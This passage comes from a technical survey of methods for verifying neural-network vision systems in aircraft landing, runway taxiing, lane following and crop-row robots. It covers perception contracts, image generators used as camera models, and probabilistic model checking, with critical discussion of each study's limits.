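Shoouri and colleagues did not vary the lighting, although changes in light caused many of the failures found in taxiing. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues looked for the conditions in which a landing system is safe. Their aircraft follows a 3-degree path from 2.3 kilometres out at 10 metres per second. It must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the approach. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's pose from them.

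This system is too large for a neural network verifier, so Li and colleagues replace the camera and perception system with a set of permitted estimates for each true state, which they call a perception contract. Their procedure adjusts the contract and the lighting together:

1. Run the perception system on about 40,000 combinations of aircraft state and lighting, and fit a contract that contains at least 91 per cent of its estimates.
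2. Compute the reachable set for the whole approach.
3. If the set stays inside the boxes, report the lighting conditions as safe. If at some moment it lies entirely outside, report a counterexample.
4. If it lies partly outside, split the set of starting states, remove lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and start again.

The lighting has two parameters, the strength of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal) and the angle of the sun relative to the runway (−0.1 to 0.6 radians). After 12 rounds, the procedure found a safe set of conditions for starts within a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high.

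| Ambient light | Sun angle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Most angles | Many conditions excluded |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.4 radians | Safe, because the sun makes up for the weak light |
| 0.95 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 0.4 radians | Excluded, because glare hides the key points |
| Above 1.15 | Most angles | Many conditions excluded |

The excluded patch at nearly normal brightness is the most useful finding. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could easily miss it, and a simple rule such as "do not land in dim light" would allow landings there.

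Li and colleagues simulated ten approaches in the excluded conditions to see whether those conditions were dangerous or just not proven safe. Eight violated the requirement. All 30 simulated approaches in the conditions reported as safe met it.

They also tried a larger box of starting states, with heights from 100 to 140 metres. The procedure returned a counterexample, a smaller group of starting states and lighting conditions from which the aircraft should always fail. The aircraft failed in all 30 simulations.

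The proof assumes that every estimate falls inside the contract, but the final contract contained only 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. In the 30 safe approaches, it contained 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates, leaving an average of 14 per approach outside. One of the 30 runs left the computed reachable set but stayed within the required boxes. The loop apparently corrects most of these errors, but the proof does not show that it always will.

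Li and colleagues' second system was a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its perception was so sensitive that they required the contract to contain only 70 per cent of the estimates. The computed reachable set covered all 20 test flights in the conditions reported as safe. This is encouraging, but a proof that excludes over a quarter of the sampled estimates needs a lot of support from testing.

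### Limits calculated during the approach

*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) also uses *Verse*, the reachability program behind the auto-landing analysis, to study a small vertical take-off aircraft that lands on a pad. In the most demanding of its five scenarios, the aircraft has to detect the pad with a camera and avoid another aircraft. The computed reachable set stays clear of the other aircraft. In one direction, the set is narrower than in the scenario with another aircraft but no camera error, so adding a source of uncertainty does not always widen the computed set.

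Landing research in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on assessing each estimate as it arrives. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates a protection level, a probabilistic bound on the pose error that allows for an undetected fault such as a mislabelled runway corner. The system can compare this bound with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines calibrated uncertainty with a monitor that rejects faulty outputs.

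Such monitors could address the main weakness of the perception contract, which is that 92.4 per cent of estimates are good but the contract does not help an aircraft that receives a bad one. A warning would let the aircraft abandon the approach in time. A proof of the whole loop would then also have to cover the abandoned approach and the chance that the monitor misses a fault.

Landing studies are also limited by their data. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, notes that these studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator. If a contract is fitted to images of one simulated runway, far fewer of the same system's estimates may fall within it at another airport.

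## Runway taxiing: a trained image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues also relied on a single simulated runway, but they learned their camera model from its images instead of calculating it from geometry. They trained a neural network to generate runway images, connected it to the Cessna's taxiing controller, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the network can generate. In a thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), Katz lists the work as a 2021 conference paper and a 2022 journal article. Later studies have used the same taxiing problem to test improved methods.

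### Four inputs instead of 128 pixels

The generator takes the cross-track error, the heading error and two latent variables, and returns an image of 8 by 16 pixels, the perception network's input format. The latent variables account for whatever can differ between two pictures taken from the same position and heading. Varying them over all their permitted values at a fixed position and heading produces a set of images that stands in for everything the camera might capture there.

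Joined to the perception network, the generator gives the verifier a single network from four numbers to an estimated position and heading.

The generator has four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and an output layer, and the perception network has three hidden layers and an output layer. That makes nine layers, but Cai and colleagues list only eight for the joined network. The generator ends with weighted sums and the perception network begins with them. Two weighted sums in a row can be written as one, so the two layers were probably merged, which removes the image as a separate step. Of the 1,056 ReLU units in the joined network, 1,024 belong to the generator, so nearly all of the verifier's work goes into the generator.

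### Learning to draw one stretch of runway

According to the project's code, *CS236G_VerifyGAN* by Katz, Corso and Strong, the perception network was trained on 51,463 images from weaving runs down the entire runway. The generator was trained on 10,000 images from random places on one clean stretch 200 metres long. The proof therefore covers the controller on only part of the runway it learned to follow. It does not cover a painted strip like the one that misled the network in Chakraborty and Bansal's search, unless the clean stretch contains one.

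Each of the 10,000 images has a label for the distance along the runway, but the generator does not receive that distance. The distance determines whether the aircraft is beside a painted dash or a gap, so the hidden variables have to account for that difference instead.

Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and each round of training adjusts the generator to make that harder. Both networks also receive the aircraft's position and heading, so the discriminator can reject a realistic image that doesn't match them.

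The convolutional generator, which has 2.76 million parameters by Akinwande and colleagues' count, was too large to verify easily. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network with 232,000 parameters to copy its output.

Another generator had mode collapse, a common failure of GAN training in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image regardless of the hidden variables. This can happen because the discriminator checks only whether images look real, and a generator can pass that check with little variety. The fault is easy to miss in verification because fewer kinds of image give a narrower range of steering angles, which makes the proof easier. For example, a generator that produced only images of painted dashes would never test the controller in the gaps between them, where Julian and colleagues found the controller easiest to mislead.

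In the generator that the team kept, some extreme values of the hidden variables produced images with visible artefacts, so the team limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. If they originally ran from −1 to 1, as is common, the limit kept 64 per cent of the possible pairs. Removing images that no camera could take is reasonable, since the controller might fail on them in ways that don't matter in practice, but the discarded pairs may also have included realistic images, which the proof then doesn't cover.

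### One cell, worked through

The grid covers positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees either way. The program halves each range until the cells are at most 0.2 metres by 0.5 degrees, which takes seven halvings and gives 16,384 cells of 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. With 10,000 training images, at least 6,384 cells contain no image, and the generator's output for those cells has to be inferred from images taken elsewhere.

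This example uses the cell from 2.06 to 2.23 metres and from 0 to 0.47 degrees. The estimates in the first step are invented for illustration, and the later steps follow from them.

1. Bound the estimates. Suppose that for every state in the cell and every permitted pair of hidden variables, the position estimate lies between 1.9 and 2.4 metres and the heading estimate between −0.5 and 1.0 degrees.
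2. Bound the steering. The sharpest angle is −0.74 × 2.4 − 0.44 × 1.0 = −2.22 degrees, and the weakest is −0.74 × 1.9 + 0.44 × 0.5 = −1.19 degrees.
3. Apply the motion model for one second with the steering fixed. The aircraft turns between 1.19 and 2.22 degrees towards the centreline, so its heading ends between −2.22 and −0.72 degrees. Its position ends between 1.97 and 2.23 metres.
4. List every cell that this box touches. It overlaps two position intervals and four heading intervals, so there are eight possible next cells.

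A verifier can bound the steering directly. The project's code does this with mixed-integer programming, which gives each ReLU unit a variable for "on" or "off" and searches the combinations for the smallest and largest output. The code also has an approximate method for larger networks, where the exact search might never finish.

A real cell can have more successors than the cell in the example. Cai and colleagues plot one, roughly 5 metres from the centreline, for which the same procedure gives 18 successors.

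The analysis lets the hidden variables take any permitted values each second, whatever they were a second earlier. It therefore includes sequences that a real runway could not produce, such as a full minute of pictures that all show the aircraft beside a gap between dashes. This makes the proof harder, but also makes it independent of the spacing of the dashes.

### The units of the steering rule

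The calculation above takes the estimated heading and the steering angle in degrees. The project's code supports this, because Katz and colleagues label each training image with a cross-track error in metres and a heading error in degrees. The steering angle must be converted to radians before most programs can take its tangent.

Akinwande and colleagues restate the problem with the heading in radians but keep the factors −0.74 and −0.44. The steering angle can only be in degrees, so a heading error of 10 degrees, entered as 0.17 radians, would change the steering by less than 0.1 degrees instead of 4.4. The aircraft would then weave across the centreline in slowly growing swings. This does not affect the published comparison, because it measures only the images for this problem, but anyone who copies the equations would be analysing a different controller.

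This rule also differs from the one in the stress tests, where Julian and colleagues set the rudder command to 0.015 times the position estimate plus 0.008 times the heading estimate. The failures they found and the later proof therefore concern systems with similar perception but different steering rules.

### From a list of moves to a proof

Once every cell has its list of next cells, the neural networks are no longer needed. The remaining step is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the failures. Each cell c gets a mark F(c), which is 1 if any part of the cell lies beyond the runway edge and 0 otherwise. The program then goes through the other cells repeatedly and applies

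F(c) = the largest F(c′) among the next cells c′

until no mark changes. A cell ends up with a 1 if any chain of listed moves leads from it off the runway. If it keeps its 0, no such chain exists, however long the run lasts. Katz had earlier used a similar calculation with probabilities in place of the ones and zeros, to bound the risk of a mid-air collision.

To check the second property, that the aircraft approaches the centreline, the program follows the same lists forwards from the starting cells until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

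Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it, as long as the heading error is small. They also found that the reachable set shrinks to a band near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The convergence result covers aircraft that start up to 10 metres from the centreline and point up to 10 degrees away from the runway's direction. Some of these aircraft leave the runway before they converge. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres from the centreline and points 10 degrees outward reaches about 10.3 metres before it turns back. It meets the requirement to approach the centreline but violates the one to stay on the runway.

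### Inconclusive cells near the edge

The cells that the analysis could not prove safe lie near the runway edge. Some of them contain real failures, like the start just described. Others may be safe but marked 1 because a box was too large, because the box was rounded up to whole grid cells, or because the generator can produce an image that the camera can't.

Cai and colleagues compared the original method with a tighter analysis on two changed versions of the problem. In the first, they doubled the width and height of the cells and started within 9 metres and 10 degrees. The original method could not prove safety because its reachable set crossed the runway edge, but the tighter analysis proved it with the same large cells. In the second, they trained the controller for less time, so it converged more slowly. The original method failed at 15 seconds, and the tighter analysis again succeeded.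 Within each version, both analyses used the same controller and generator, so the failure to prove safety came from the original method.

Simulated runs can show which of these cells contain real failures. Katz and colleagues include a program that moves the aircraft using the two simple equations but takes its images from X-Plane. A failure that appears with X-Plane images but not with generated ones would reveal a gap in the generator.

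Katz compares the map of safe cells with one for a controller that receives the true position and heading, to separate the camera's effect from the controller's. The simulator studies used perfect estimates for the same purpose.

### A smaller band at a high price

Cai and colleagues tightened the original method in two steps. They first kept track of which steering angles go with which positions in a cell, then also analysed two seconds at a time so that they rounded to whole cells less often. They ran all three versions on the same generator and controller.

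| Method | Cells after 1 s, from one cell | Cells after 2 s, from one cell | Cells in the final band | Band stops changing | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 55 | 661 | 22 s | Not reported |
| Position and steering linked | 13 | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Linked, two seconds at a time | Not reported | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The best version shrinks the original method's final band by 64 per cent, from 661 cells to 240. In area, that is roughly the difference between a rectangle 5.3 metres wide and one 2 metres wide, both 10 degrees high. The aircraft's behaviour is identical in all three rows, so the extra area consists of states that it never reaches in the model.

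The convergence times are a poor guide to the aircraft's behavior, because Cai and colleagues count a band as converged only when its cells stop changing, and a smaller band can take longer to settle. Their rerun of the original method took 22 seconds to converge, while Katz and colleagues reported 16. Cai and colleagues do not explain the difference, which might come from a stricter test of convergence or from small differences in the steering bounds.

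Linking position and steering took 51 hours of computing time, or about 11 seconds per cell, which seems well justified. Analysing two seconds at a time took 77 times as much computing time, nearly 15 minutes per cell, and removed another 37 per cent of the band. That is a lot of computing for a narrower band in the original problem, where the looser methods had already shown convergence. Analysing two seconds at a time was more useful in the version with large cells, where linking position and steering was not enough to prove safety.

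### Recall: which real images the generator can draw

To assess how well the generator stands in for the camera, Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of real images that the generator can reproduce to within a chosen tolerance. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones. Recall matters more for safety because the proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot reproduce, whereas unrealistic extra images only make the proof harder.

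Recall depends on the largest deviation allowed between a real image and its match, so Katz plots recall against that deviation for both the current generator and a previous version. A better generator's curve rises at smaller deviations. Mode collapse lowers recall because real images of the kinds the generator fails to produce have no close match among the generated ones. The program compares the real images with a finite sample of the infinitely many the generator can produce, so a larger sample can raise recall.

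High recall is still much weaker than a guarantee. Katz describes recall as a test on the training data, so it measures how well the generator reproduces images it has already learned from, all of which come from the same 200 metres. A match should also come from the same state, because the generator does not cover the real camera if it can produce an image only for a position 2 metres from where the camera took it. The project's example code passes the real images to the recall function without their positions and headings, which suggests that this early version allowed matches between different states.

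Even a close match between generated and real images may not be close enough. Akinwande and colleagues report that, with the hidden variables at the middle of their range, the small generator's images differ from real ones by a root mean square error of 0.0407, so a pixel is typically off by about 4 per cent of the brightness range. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the taxiway with changes of at most 2.8 per cent, though they chose the worst possible pattern for every image. The generator's errors do not follow such a pattern, and other hidden values may give a closer match. Still, errors of this size are too large to dismiss because the images look alike.

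### What would carry the proof over to the camera

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which such a proof would apply to the real camera. First, for every state and every environment, some choice of hidden variables must produce an image within distance ε of the real one. Second, the verifier must check all images within ε of the generated ones, not just the generated images themselves. If both conditions hold, the computed reachable set contains every state that the real system can reach.

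This replaces the vague question of whether the generator is good with a number that someone can try to measure. It also brings back the pixel disturbances that the generator was meant to avoid. If ε allowed every pixel to change by 2.8 per cent, the set would include disturbances like those Julian and colleagues found, and the small taxiing network would probably fail.

Ma and colleagues tested the condition on their own taxiing system in X-Plane, which uses a forward-facing camera and the same 8-by-16 format. They took generators with 2 to 64 hidden variables and, for each image in a separate test set, searched for the values that gave the closest match. The average error fell quickly as the number of variables rose, so the two in the original proof are probably too few for a close match. The search can miss the best match, which makes the measured errors larger than the true ones. But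 the condition concerns the worst image, and the average can be low even when a few images match badly.

The main experiments used ten hidden variables and, to save computing, tested 2,000 random starting states instead of covering them all. Each start was checked against every image the generator could produce, and a statistical bound extended the result to other starts from the same distribution. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share of safe starts is at least the verified share minus 3 percentage points, so even if all 2,000 passed, the guarantee would be 97 per cent.

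### Sharper images without a new proof

Akinwande and colleagues compared the original generators with their own world models, a different kind of trained image generator, on 1,002 of the 10,000 taxiing images. They used root mean square error, which is lower for a closer match, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark and is higher for a closer match.

| Generator | Parameters | Root mean square error | Structural similarity |
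|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Small ReLU copy | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The small ReLU network is about as accurate as the convolutional GAN it copies. The largest world model has almost the same number of parameters as the ReLU network, but its error is 21 per cent lower, even though the test favoured the ReLU network. The original GAN was trained on all 10,000 images, including the 1,002 test images, which were not used to train the world models. The figures for the convolutional GAN come from a retrained version, as the original was not available.

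However, the test used only one image per state from each generator, with the hidden variables in the middle of their range. A generator that always drew an average of a dash and a gap might score well without being able to draw either clearly. A proof needs the full range of images from each state, which recall is meant to measure. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with their better images, so the proofs for this benchmark still depend on the generator from 2021.

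### Noise that the generator never learned

*SAVER* (2024) gives an indication of what can happen outside the generator's range. The toolbox uses sampled runs to estimate how likely a system is to meet a requirement. In the taxiing test, the Cessna starts 5 metres from the centreline with a heading of 10 degrees, and random noise disturbs every pixel of the small images. The Cessna must be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing, with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

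The aircraft did not meet the requirement. To reach 90 per cent, the permitted band had to be 0.9 or 1.25 metres wider on each side, depending on the statistical method. Taxiing the 100 metres takes 20 seconds, and Katz and colleagues' reachable set had settled near the centreline within 16. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on images without this noise.

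## Lane and row following: bounding the perception error on ground vehicles

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) avoid the gap between generated and real images by leaving images out of the analysis. They calculate how wrong the position estimate can be at each state without endangering the vehicle, then count how often the real perception system stays within that limit. They apply the method to a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane and a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

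The car's perception system, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. Each image contains 393,216 numbers, compared with 128 for the small TaxiNet. Two 18-layer networks find the pixels that belong to lane markings. Ordinary computer vision programs then fit curves to those pixels, convert them to a view from above, and calculate the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading error.

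### From a safe error to a bound

The car drives at 2.8 metres per second along a straight lane 4 metres wide and receives a new estimate every 0.1 seconds. It fails if the centre of its front axle gets more than 2 metres from the lane centre. To rule this out, Hsieh and colleagues combine the offset d, in metres, and the heading error ψ, in radians, into a single tracking error:

V = √(d² + ψ²)

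If V never grows, the car can't drift out of the lane. They divide the starting region, which covers offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees in either direction, into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they do the following:

1. Run LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images taken from the cell, and fit a linear formula that gives its typical estimate for each true state. This captures any regular bias.
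2. Use an optimisation program to find the estimate closest to the typical one that would make V grow from some state in the cell.
3. Draw a circle around the typical estimate with a radius just short of that distance. From every state in the cell, any estimate inside the circle leaves V the same or smaller.
4. Count how many of LaneNet's estimates on test images fall inside the circle.

If even the typical estimate would increase V, no circle exists and the cell's score is zero. Computing the circles for a whole grid took 4.5 to 22.5 minutes, far less time than the tighter taxiing analyses took.

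### One state, worked through

Hsieh and colleagues give the example of the cell between 0.9 and 1.2 metres from the lane centre, with the car pointing 12 to 15 degrees further outward. The state with the least room for error is the corner at 0.9 metres and 12 degrees, where V is 0.924.

The steering rule turns the wheels back towards the lane centre by the heading error plus arctan(0.45d/2.8). With perfect estimates, the steering angle is 12 + 8.2 = 20.2 degrees. One step later, the car is 0.860 metres out and points 8.8 degrees outward, so V has fallen to 0.874.

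V does not increase as long as the wheels turn back by at least 10.7 degrees. If the position estimate is correct, the heading estimate can therefore be as low as 2.5 degrees, an error of 9.5 degrees. If the heading estimate is correct, the position estimate can place the car up to 14 centimetres on the wrong side of the centre, an error of 1.04 metres.

The circle allows much less error in position than in heading because it treats a metre and a radian as equal distances. If LaneNet's typical estimate is correct, the radius is about 0.16, which permits a heading error of 0.16 radians (9.4 degrees) but a position error of only 16 centimetres. An estimate that is wrong by half a metre but has the right heading falls outside the circle, even though the car would steer well enough. The measured share therefore understates how often LaneNet's estimates are harmless. Hsieh and colleagues note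 that the method also works with other shapes and scalings, and an ellipse stretched along the position axis would probably fit this car better.

### What the proof covers

For every state in the grid, the calculation proves that V does not grow if the next estimate lies inside the circle. The largest V in the starting region is 1.23, so a car whose estimates always stay inside the circle never gets more than 1.23 metres from the lane centre. The middle of the axle therefore stays at least 77 centimetres from the lane marking, and half the car's width has to fit in that space.

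This argument also requires the car to stay in the grid, which a shrinking V does not guarantee. If a car is 1.2 metres from the centre and points 15 degrees inward, a permitted estimate can make the controller steer it to nearly 16 degrees, where no cell has a bound. V still falls because the car is returning to the centre, so this is more likely a gap in the argument than a danger. A grid with a wider range of headings might close the gap.

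Hsieh and colleagues also checked the program code with CBMC, a verifier for C programs. They gave it the steering and motion code and a stand-in for perception that can return any estimate inside the circle, and CBMC confirmed the result. This check matters because code can differ from the equations it implements. For example, the steering code uses a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

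### How often LaneNet stays inside the bound

The test images come from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Hsieh and colleagues publish the share inside the circle as colour maps. In the finest grid, several of the 160 cells score above 90 per cent. Smaller cells score better because a linear formula fits a small region more closely and a single difficult state limits the radius over a smaller area. Scores also rise when the test images come only from two-lane roads. The published maps pool the day and dawn images, so they don't show the effect of lighting. The project's public repository, *Approximated Abstract Perception Experiments*, includes the simulator, so someone could measure day and dawn separately.

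The share is close to zero when the car is in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. V is zero there, so almost any steering increases it, and only a near-perfect estimate counts as safe. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the car is in no danger. They also removed the problem by proving a weaker property, that V never exceeds 1.27. A single wrong estimate cannot raise V from zero past 1.27 in a tenth of a second, so the new bound permits any estimate there.

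The scores stayed low in two corners of the map, where the car is far from the centre and points further outward. The worked example comes from one of these corners. With perfect estimates the car turns back at once, so the low scores must come from LaneNet, not from the steering rule. The evidence is therefore weakest in the states where a mistake has the worst consequences.

If 90 per cent of the estimates from a cell's 300 images fall inside the circle, the true share is at least 83.8 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so as many as 16 of the 160 lower limits could be expected to be wrong. Even with a true share of 90 per cent, at ten estimates per second, one estimate falls outside the circle every second on average, and the proof does not cover what happens after that.

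Hsieh and colleagues therefore compared closed-loop runs of the car with LaneNet, with perfect estimates, and with random estimates drawn from the circles of the coarsest grid, using 50 simulations of three seconds each. The average tracking error with the random estimates was close to the error with LaneNet. This supports using the circles to describe typical behaviour, but each run covered only 8.4 metres of road, and average error is weak evidence about rare failures.

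### Between rows of crops

The farm robot follows the same analysis with a different vehicle, network and steering rule.

| | Lane-following car | Crop-row robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.8 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Estimates per second | 10 | 20 |
| Perception | LaneNet and curve fitting | ResNet-18, a standard image network |
| Failure | More than 2 m from the lane centre | More than 0.38 m from the row centre, or a heading error above 30° |
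| Region analysed | 1.2 m and 15° either way | 0.228 m and 30° either way |
| Conditions | Three road widths, day and dawn | Three stages of corn, two of tobacco |
| Finest grid | 160 cells | 400 cells |

Beyond 0.38 metres the robot hits the plants. Beyond 30 degrees the network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may not recover. (The published formula joins the two conditions with "and", which would excuse a robot that hits the corn while driving straight, but the text makes clear that either one is a failure.)

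The maps look much like the car's, with low scores near equilibrium and in the two outward-pointing corners, and better scores in finer grids. The proof is weaker, however, because Hsieh and colleagues use a different tracking error for the robot:

V = |ψ + arctan(0.1d)|

An offset of 0.38 metres adds only 2.2 degrees to this error, so the error comes almost entirely from heading. A robot that is 20 centimetres from the row centre and points 5 degrees outward has an error of about 6 degrees. It could turn back so slowly that the error stayed at 6 degrees, and it would then hit the corn after a little over two seconds. Proving that this error never grows therefore does not prove that the robot avoids the plants. Proving that it does would require showing that the error shrinks fast enough, or using an error that gives the offset more weight.

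The choice of error also determines where the bound becomes impossibly tight. In the preprint *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, the low scores fell in different places on the same three grids for the car. With the type of error used for the robot, they formed a diagonal band through the states where heading and offset cancel out. When the error included only the offset, the band lay along the lane centre. With the error √(d² + ψ²), the low scores formed only a spot in the middle.

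### Why prove one half and test the other

Hsieh and colleagues prove that the vehicle behaves well if the estimates stay inside the bound, and they sample images to find out how often the estimates do. They give several reasons for not trying to prove that the estimates always stay inside it. Such a proof would be at least as hard as verifying the network, and LaneNet is far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle. It would also need the missing formula for the camera. Sampling can estimate the share of images that meet the bound as precisely as needed, given enough images. The bound is also simple enough for an engineer to read, and the map shows where to improve the perception system.

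*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) also argues that an engineer who watches only for accidents learns just whether the vehicle avoided one on that drive. If the engineer checks each estimate against the bound, a drive on a dry road also gives evidence about other speeds and wet roads, because the bound was chosen to keep the vehicle safe in those states too. This check requires a test site with extra sensors that measure the vehicle's true position and heading.

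Dividing the work this way is sensible, but most of the risk lies in the sampled half. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly, and these are not uniformly distributed in real driving. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes up this problem by building a perception model from sampled runs, deriving a safety guarantee from it, and then validating the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate.

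A guarantee can also be derived from samples by assuming that perception changes smoothly, as *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) does for vehicles with linear equations of motion. If a small movement can change the estimate only slightly, images taken close together are enough to bound the error at every position between them. The assumption might be hard to defend for LaneNet, whose estimate could jump if it identified a neighbouring lane as the vehicle's own.

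### Bounds with a freer shape

As the worked example shows, a circle only roughly describes which estimation errors are safe. Astorga and colleagues allow other shapes by writing the bound, a perception contract like the one for landing, as a logical formula that relates the true state to the estimate. They start with a set of images for which every estimate is harmless, and look for a formula that includes all of those estimates but no dangerous ones. A decision-tree program proposes a formula and a logic solver checks it. If the solver finds an estimate that the formula permits but that would break the safety requirement, it returns that case as a counterexample and the program proposes a new formula.

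They tested this on the same car and farm robot, and report that the contracts also fitted images from later closed-loop runs well. The requirement can simply be that the car stays in its lane, which allows large perception errors in the middle and only small ones near the edge. This is the reverse of what is allowed when the error must never grow, and much closer to what a driver would expect.

Both studies fix the range of conditions in advance, whereas Li and colleagues search for safe lighting conditions in their landing contracts. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generalises the lane-following contracts so that they can also prove that a system settles towards its target.

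### Checking the steering without the car

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) again use generated images in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, SEVIN, checks networks that turn a road image directly into a steering command. They collected images and steering commands from the CARLA driving simulator's autopilot and reduced each image to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels.

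Parameshwaran and Wang then trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each 5,120-pixel image to eight numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Images with similar steering commands tend to lie close together in this eight-dimensional space. For each range of commands, they drew a convex shape around the corresponding points and enlarged it slightly. They then joined the decoder to the steering network and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether any point in the shape leads to a command outside the range.

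The study checked five properties. Two require that the network never steer right on a left-turn image or left on a right-turn image. The other three require the steering command to stay within the range for a left turn, nearly straight driving and a right turn, respectively. The study also trained more autoencoders on a mixture of clean images and images with vertical motion blur or altered brightness.

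| Steering network | Images | Properties that failed |
|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet and ResNet18 | Unaltered | None |
| NvidiaNet | Brightness 80–120% | Right-turn range |
| NvidiaNet | Brightness 60–140% | Right-turn range |
| NvidiaNet | Blur of 1–2 pixels | None |
| NvidiaNet | Blur of 3–4 pixels | Right-turn range |
| ResNet18 | Brightness 80–120% or 60–140% | None |
| ResNet18 | Brightness 50–150% | Right-turn range; never steer left on a right turn |
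| ResNet18 | Blur of up to 6 pixels | None |

The most serious failure occurs with ResNet18 at 50 to 150 per cent brightness, where at least one image in the right-turn shape makes the network steer left or not steer at all. The written summary describes worse performance than these results show, with NvidiaNet failing at both blur levels and ResNet18 failing under the strongest blur.

Almost every successful check took less than a second. Checking the two direction properties directly on the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds, about seven to eleven times as long. The saving is useful, but the pixel checks were already quick, and the two methods cover different sets of images.

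The passes are weaker evidence than they look. The formal definition groups images by the steering network's own output, so an image of a right turn on which the network steers left would go in the left-turn group, and the check would not count it as a mistake. Elsewhere Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as the autopilot's commands, which would avoid this problem. The shapes also leave out points more than two standard deviations from their group's average, except any that the slight enlargement takes in, so the check misses many unusual images.

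SEVIN has no vehicle model, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave the analysis of the vehicle's motion to future work. Before adding equations of motion, an analyst would have to find out which points in the autoencoder's eight-dimensional space correspond to each position on the road, because none of the eight numbers has a fixed physical meaning. The taxiing generator, by contrast, takes position and heading as inputs. The five properties alone don't rule out a car that leaves the lane because it steers in the right direction but too weakly.

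### Small cars

With a bound like Hsieh and colleagues', retraining the network requires repeating only the sampling, not the proof about the vehicle. A proof about the network itself has to be redone or adapted, as in Habeeb's thesis.

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) propose other ways to adapt an existing safety proof. They tried their approach on a one-tenth-scale car whose network uses the camera image to pick the next point to drive towards. They give conditions under which checking a small part of the network is enough, both when engineers adjust the network's coefficients and when the car meets images outside the range that the old proof covered.

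Some of these conditions come from the set of values computed for a layer inside the network during the old proof. If the new images still produce values within that set, the old results about the later layers still hold, and only the earlier layers need checking. Other conditions come from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the new images differ from the old ones by at most 0.01 and the constant is 5, the output can change by at most 0.05. The old proof then still holds if its output bounds were at least 0.05 inside the required limits. Like SEVIN, this approach reuses a result about the network's output, so a closed-loop proof would still need a model of the car and its camera.

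A simpler sensor makes the whole loop easier to analyse. *Case Study* (2019) verifies a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Each reading is the distance to a wall in a known direction, so it can be calculated with a geometric formula, and there are only a few readings, compared with thousands of pixels in a camera image. The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of a hallway and drives for 7 seconds, through a turn and into the next hallway. The goal is to prove that it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

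The reachability tool Verisig processed the range of starting positions in slices 0.5 centimetres wide, which the analysts narrowed to 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres where a proof failed. Checking the neural network took only about 10 per cent of the total time. Most of the rest went into analysing the car's motion and especially the sensor formula, even though the sensor measured only the distance to a wall.

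## Probabilistic model checking from measured perception errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate the probability of an accident for Boeing's TaxiNet. They work out how often the mistakes counted in TaxiNet's confusion matrices, which tabulate true against reported states, combine to cause a failure. Hsieh and colleagues' count of acceptable estimates does not give this probability.

### A chain of states

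The model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a finite set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other at each step. The probabilities of leaving a state depend only on that state, and earlier steps make no difference. A program called a probabilistic model checker, in this case PRISM, answers queries about the chain such as

P=? [F (he = −1)]

In this query, `he` is the heading, and −1 marks the error state in which the heading has passed 35 degrees. `F` means "eventually", so the query computes the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches that state. A second query computes the probability that the aircraft is eventually more than 8 metres from the centreline.

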